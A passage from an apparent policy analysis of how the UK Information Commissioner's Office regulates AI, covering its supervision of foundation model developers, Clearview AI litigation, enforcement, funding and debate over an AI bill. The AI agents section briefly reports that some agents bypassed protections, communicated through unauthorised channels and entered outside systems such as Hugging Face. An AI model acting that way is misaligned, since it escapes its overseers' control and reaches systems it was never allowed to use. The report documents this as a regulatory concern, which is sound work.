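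The ICO (2026) replied by letter on 29 May. According to Ward's *Artificial Intelligence*, a note from the law firm Burges Salmon, the ICO set itself two objectives: that people should understand and control how AI systems use their data, and that organisations should know what the law requires when they deploy AI. The ICO promised the code again, along with guidance on AI agents and a resource to help small businesses and public bodies check AI tools before buying them. It also planned to release a new AI strategy within months. The letter contained little about biometrics, as Biometric Update's *UK ICO plans guidance to build public confidence in AI, biometrics deployments* observed.

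In *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, Slaughter and May had expected the code to appear in 2026. In October the ICO still described it as forthcoming, and in early November Privacy Laws & Business told its readers what to expect from it.

### Supervising the foundation model developers

After the consultation, the ICO had a list of demands on developers but little evidence that developers were meeting them. In 2025 it set up a programme to supervise them directly. According to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data.

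The ICO reported some early results in *We're influencing change to AI products and services*, published in January 2026. It credited its work with changes to generative AI services at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and said that in some cases companies had stopped processing data until they could meet their legal obligations.

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the 11 companies had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They were to give people clearer information and better ways to exercise their rights, and to assess their own safeguards more rigorously. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic has rewritten its privacy policy for non-users to explain its separate purposes for using personal data to develop models. Apple says it will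 add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and to its legitimate interests assessment, the written case for relying on that lawful ground.

These changes address the ICO's 2024 complaint about transparency, and someone who has never used an Anthropic product can now find out more about what the company does with their data. But both examples concern documents, and neither shows a company training on less personal data or removing anyone's data from a model. Some of the changes are still promises, which the ICO says it is monitoring.

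The eleventh company was xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. The ICO paused its supervision of the company after opening a formal investigation, which is still under way. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports that the investigation covers xAI and the company behind the social network X. The ICO is examining how they used personal data in connection with the Grok AI system, and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos.

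With the October announcement, the ICO also said that every developer must identify a lawful ground, be meaningfully transparent, enable people to exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. In a passage that Privacy Laws & Business quotes, it conceded that the way developers now train these models makes it technically difficult to comply with the law. It is raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government because it thinks regulators and industry cannot resolve them alone.

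Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, points out that removing a person's details from a model already trained on them is an unsolved problem. Special category data is another. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, explains that none of the exceptions in the EU version of Article 9 neatly fits model development, yet a developer that collects data this broadly is likely to pick up information about people's health or religion. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has proposed in draft guidelines that unintended collection might escape Article 9's prohibition in some cases, under strict conditions. The ICO said in its 2024 response that a developer's intentions generally don't affect whether Article 9 applies.

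The ICO's tone has softened since December 2024, when it warned developers that processing personal data without giving people effective tools to exercise their rights might be unlawful. It now treats the remaining difficulties partly as a matter for government. This may be realistic, because ordering a company to do something technically impossible amounts to ordering it to withdraw its models. It also means the ICO has accepted, at least for now, that companies can keep using training methods that it isn't sure the law permits.

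The concession doesn't quite contradict the ICO's claim in the April 2024 paper that AI risks do not require extensive cross-cutting legislation, because ministers could deal with the problem through a narrow amendment to data protection law. But the concession does weaken the suggestion that existing regulators mainly needed resources and the power to hold organisations to account, since regulators could have both and developers might still not know how to delete one person's data from a finished model.

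### AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks with limited supervision, using tools and websites and choosing many of the steps themselves. In Heaton's example, a business sets up an agent to find a customer's record, update it and send a follow-up email. The business remains responsible for how the agent uses the customer's data, even though no employee chose those steps.

In June 2025 the ICO promised a report on agents, which it published in January 2026. Slaughter and May describe the report as early-stage thinking. In one chapter, *Innovation opportunities*, the ICO took the firm position that agents "must never take actions that break the law" and discussed designing agents that comply with data protection law.

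DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that by October the ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of AI agents. Some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, communicated through unauthorised channels and got into outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

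From 8 October to 20 November 2026, the ICO ran a call for evidence, asking developers, businesses that use AI agents and outside experts how organisations are managing the risks to personal data. The ICO will use the answers in its guidance on agents and in the code of practice.

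## How observers judged leaving AI to existing regulators

In its April 2024 paper, the ICO said the UK did not need extensive new AI legislation as long as existing regulators had enough money and power. It held much the same view in February 2026, when William Malcolm, its executive director of regulatory risk and innovation, gave evidence to MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights. In the uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), Malcolm says the ICO has enough power to intervene when things go wrong, but accepts that there are "open questions around foundation models" for the government to consider.

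Within a month of the paper, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that the success of the regulator-led model would depend largely on regulators' powers, coordination and resources. They did not reject the model and thought the UK was entitled to its own approach, noting criticism that the EU's AI Act was top-down and prescriptive. But they wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if existing powers proved insufficient, and to report to Parliament every quarter on how well the approach was working.

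### The case for existing regulators

Supporters of the model tend to point first to how varied AI is. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), told the February hearing that AI "is not one thing", since it includes both live facial recognition and general-purpose chatbots. She thought the government should first fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work.

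At the same hearing, Ofcom's Andrew Breeze asked whether AI is more like electricity, in which case ministers can leave its effects to the regulators of the sectors where people use it, or more like medicines, in which case it may need a specialist regulator. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, preferred the comparison with medicines. She said that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator, and that AI also combines big business, great benefits and potential damage.

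The comparison with medicines fits some AI systems better than others. A medicines regulator approves a drug for particular conditions, but a general-purpose model can both write poems and rank job applicants, and a regulator could not assess every use before release. It could still test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, which matter regardless of what most customers use the model for.

techUK, the technology industry's trade association, thought the regulators' 2024 plans had begun to show the benefits of the UK's approach. The EU bans some uses of AI outright, including emotion recognition in the workplace. The ICO had warned about emotion analysis and made biometrics a priority, without a ban, and techUK considered this more flexible. That was a reasonable argument in 2024, but the ICO does not appear to have finished the guidance it promised on such tools, so a UK employer still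 has to work out from general principles whether it may use one.

Simon and colleagues went further and said the ICO could be a "de facto AI regulator". They reasoned that data protection law applies from the design of a system to its use, and that many of the law's principles match the government's. If they were right, the UK would get some of the benefits of an AI regulator without creating one. They also predicted that far-reaching AI legislation was unlikely to come soon, which has proved correct.

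### Powers

The ICO can demand information from an organisation and order it to change or stop what it is doing with personal data. For the most serious breaches of the UK GDPR, it can also fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum could be billions of pounds for the largest AI developers.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the ICO new powers to compel witnesses and require technical reports. Malcolm said the ICO will be able to have an outside expert examine how a company built and tested a model, at the company's expense. He expected this to help detect bias.

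The ICO does not approve products before release. Malcolm told Chakrabarti that companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk processing, but that it has "no veto as such".

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, was more concerned about what regulators do not cover. In October 2025 he told a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025) that the UK regulated AI "only incidentally and not well". Outside safety-focused fields such as medicine, he said, very few rules apply to developing, hosting, selling or buying AI. He also said that recruitment, employment and much of the public sector, including benefits and tax administration, have no regulator of their own, and that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools.

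The ICO can act in many of these areas, as it did in the Serco case and the recruitment audits, but only over the use of personal data. An employer could handle applicants' data lawfully and still use a tool that is bad at choosing staff.

Stephenson gave the example of HM Revenue and Customs, which had tried to identify people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases it identified, the person had not left permanently. The records could miss someone who returned to Northern Ireland by land from the Republic of Ireland. The accuracy principle in data protection law arguably covers such mistakes, but Stephenson thought this area might need additional regulation or support.

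Some gaps in regulators' powers are deliberate. Breeze at first said he could not immediately think of an AI issue that none of the three regulators at the hearing covered. He later acknowledged that Ofcom has no power over legal misinformation, except where it falls within the rules protecting children, and that he knew of no other UK body with that power. Parliament had decided to leave such misinformation out of the Online Safety Act.

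### The Clearview AI case

The April 2024 paper cites a case that partly determines how far the ICO's powers extend abroad. Clearview AI, a US company, copied images of people from the web and social media into a database that its customers could search using facial recognition. In May 2022 the ICO fined the company £7.5 million. Pinsent Masons reports that the ICO also ordered Clearview to delete UK residents' data and stop adding more from public sources.

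When the ICO published the paper, it had lost this case at the First-tier Tribunal. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that in October 2023 the tribunal found Clearview's activities to be within the territorial scope of data protection law but outside its material scope (the kinds of activity it covers). Clearview provided its services to foreign law enforcement and government agencies. The tribunal concluded that the ICO had no jurisdiction to issue the fine or the order.

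The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. It accepted three of the ICO's four grounds of appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The tribunal held that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that having foreign government customers did not put the company beyond UK data protection law.

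That settled only whether the ICO could act against Clearview. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law* (2026) notes that the Upper Tribunal did not decide whether the fine should stand and sent that question back to the First-tier Tribunal. On 19 December 2025, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction. The case does not appear to have gone further, so more than four years after the fine, no tribunal seems to have decided whether Clearview broke the law.

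If the ruling survives, it will give the ICO broad jurisdiction over foreign companies that monitor people in the UK. It is less directly useful against a developer that trains a model on scraped data without monitoring anyone. The ICO would then need another connection to the UK, such as an office or a service offered to people there, though most large developers have such a connection.

A company willing to litigate can delay the ICO for years, as Clearview has done. Slaughter and May's *London calling* called it unsurprising that the ICO had avoided such expensive appeals in more recent cases by settling, as it did with the companies Advanced and Capita. The prospect of long, expensive appeals may also help explain why the ICO sought voluntary changes from the large AI developers.

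### Coordination

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee worried that overlapping remits would confuse consumers, companies and regulators. Malcolm Dowden had described the same problem to Pinsent Masons, saying regulators were having to find the limits of their remits. The MPs wanted the government's planned steering committee to be able to guide regulators and, where necessary, direct them, while respecting their independence. They also suggested joint investigations and a simpler way for one regulator to refer a case to another.

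The main forum for this cooperation is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its four members keep their own powers, and the forum cannot overrule them. Simon and colleagues credited it with joint work on AI's benefits and harms, discussions of generative AI and research into third-party auditors. They thought this degree of cooperation was unusual in Europe.

In 2024 the DRCF set up an AI and Digital Hub to answer questions that involve more than one regulator. A company designing an AI mortgage adviser, for example, might need to know about both data protection and financial rules. The hub had evidently not met all of the demand for such answers by February 2026, when Malcolm said that businesses sometimes criticised regulatory sandboxes because they wanted answers from every relevant regulator. He said the ICO was involved in work on cross-regulator sandboxes.

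The ICO also planned a joint statement with the Competition and Markets Authority on foundation models, where the two regulators' aims can conflict. Making a dominant company share its data might help competitors, but it would also give more companies access to people's information. The ICO and Ofcom issued a joint statement on online safety and data protection around the time the paper came out.

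The investigations into Grok test how well the regulators cooperate. The ICO is examining how xAI and X used personal data, while Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act. Breeze said one of Ofcom's grounds was whether the company had properly taken privacy rights into account, so the two investigations overlap. The regulators are well placed to cooperate because they share an office and talk regularly.

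Other regulators have looser ties to the DRCF. The EHRC is not a member, but it worked with the forum on a one-off project on fairness in AI. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that the legal landscape was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated AI regulation.

techUK had seen signs of this unevenness in the 2024 plans. It considered those of the four DRCF members the most comprehensive, and described the ICO's as "business as usual" from a regulator already familiar with AI. By contrast, it called the energy regulator Ofgem's plan a "light update", and it thought the EHRC and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, desperately needed more resources.

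### Resourcing

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million the government had offered regulators "clearly insufficient". It calculated that an equal split among the 14 regulators asked for plans would give each about £714,000. That was roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's reported UK turnover in the year to June 2023. The MPs suggested that the government consider a levy on industry.

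The regulators' own costs put the £10 million in context better than the comparison with Microsoft does, because a company's turnover is a poor guide to the cost of regulating it. The ICO spent £106.4 million in 2025/26, including £79.6 million on staff, according to its *Financial Report* (2026). An equal share of the £10 million would have covered less than 1% of that spending. The ICO had about 1,050 staff in 2025, at an average cost of around £76,000 each, so its share would have paid for about nine people for a year.

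Nine people would have made much more difference at the MHRA, which, according to techUK, had about three full-time staff working on AI as a medical device in 2024 and expected to have 7.5 a year later. But the £10 million was for discrete projects and, as techUK pointed out, did not raise regulators' overall funding. techUK suggested that regulators could share experts and computing capacity if they could not get more money.

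The ICO's finances are now fairly comfortable. Its income rose from £93.1 million in 2024/25 to £111.9 million in 2025/26, mainly because it collected more in the fees that organisations pay for using personal data. It finished the year £5.5 million better off than budgeted and returned £0.9 million of government grant. This money has to pay for all its work, most of which is not about AI, but the accounts do not suggest that a shortage of money is the main limit on its AI work.

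The EHRC has a much stronger claim to be underfunded. Stephenson said its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which she called a 35% cut over the last ten years. The government had said it would discuss regulators' future capacity needs before its spending review, but she said it had not done so with the EHRC. Ofcom, meanwhile, has around 60 experts in AI and machine learning.

These differences matter to the ICO because many AI cases also involve discrimination. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the facial recognition system, which was less accurate on black faces, did not recognise him. The driver could not have afforded to take the case to court without the EHRC's support.

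### The ICO's enforcement record

Some critics think the ICO's main problem is that it seldom uses its powers. The legal scholar David Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, described a "severe and serious weakening" of regulation. He found that the ICO had issued no UK GDPR enforcement notices in 2024/25, the year after its AI paper presented its notices to Serco as evidence that the ICO would act.

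Open Rights Group's campaign page *Reset the ICO* criticises the regulator more broadly. It says the ICO took "regulatory action" in only one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024, and that it too often issues reprimands instead of fines. More than 70 organisations and experts have called for an inquiry into the ICO. The 2024 complaints cover all of data protection, and many probably did not justify formal action, so the figure cannot show how often the ICO ignored serious misuse of AI. But one case is very few under any reasonable estimate of how many complaints had merit.

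Malcolm defended the ICO's approach at the February hearing, though he was not replying directly to these critics. He said working with developers before they finish a product is among the most effective things the ICO does. He also said the ICO has to put its resources where they will have the most impact, and would not hesitate to use its new powers when the public needed protection. The changes Stan reports at ten AI developers partly support Malcolm's first point, since the ICO obtained them without years of litigation.

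The ICO has also imposed larger fines since Erdos wrote. According to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026), its fines totalled £33.8 million for the year, including more than £14 million for Reddit. Of that, £18.3 million was still under appeal when the ICO published its annual report. These fines weaken the claim that the regulator has given up on formal enforcement, but they do not show how strict it is about AI.

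### Plans for an AI law

The Labour government elected in July 2024 has not introduced a general AI bill. Labour's manifesto included a commitment on the safe development of the most advanced models, but Birtwistle reported in October 2025 that a consultation on the promised bill had apparently been delayed until 2026. He expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for much broader changes. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out proposals for a ban on some uses, prior approval for other high-risk systems, fewer requirements for low-risk AI, and a single AI regulator with power to impose sanctions. The committee's main complaint was that existing laws apply mostly when someone uses a system, and so put responsibility on users instead of designers. Data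 protection law is a partial exception, because the ICO can investigate how a developer trained a model.

Privacy International complained in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for the government's reply passed without any commitments. In its response, published on 20 November, the government stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later Andy Burnham, now Prime Minister, told MPs that agreement on international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes to secure that agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. The government has set no timetable for an AI bill.

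Ministers have given different reasons for waiting. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. The lawyer John Buyers, quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought Narayan was overstating the legal position. Copyright owners can sue a developer that copies their work without permission, but this right is different from a ban on training.

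Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a better argument on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that he is concerned Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passes a law on frontier AI. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to US systems if a new regulator is created. These are serious risks for a country that depends on foreign developers. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

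Reynolds was speaking about a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, and his argument is weaker against many of the joint committee's other proposals. A duty on employers and public bodies to tell people when they use AI to make important decisions would be unlikely to drive away a US developer. The ICO already enforces UK law against the same developers, and ten of them agreed to changes in response. But those changes were modest, so they are weak evidence of how the companies would react to compulsory testing.

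The government is, however, seeking some new powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government proposed a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The clause would give these powers to the government itself, which departs from the policy of leaving AI to independent regulators such as the ICO. Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI.
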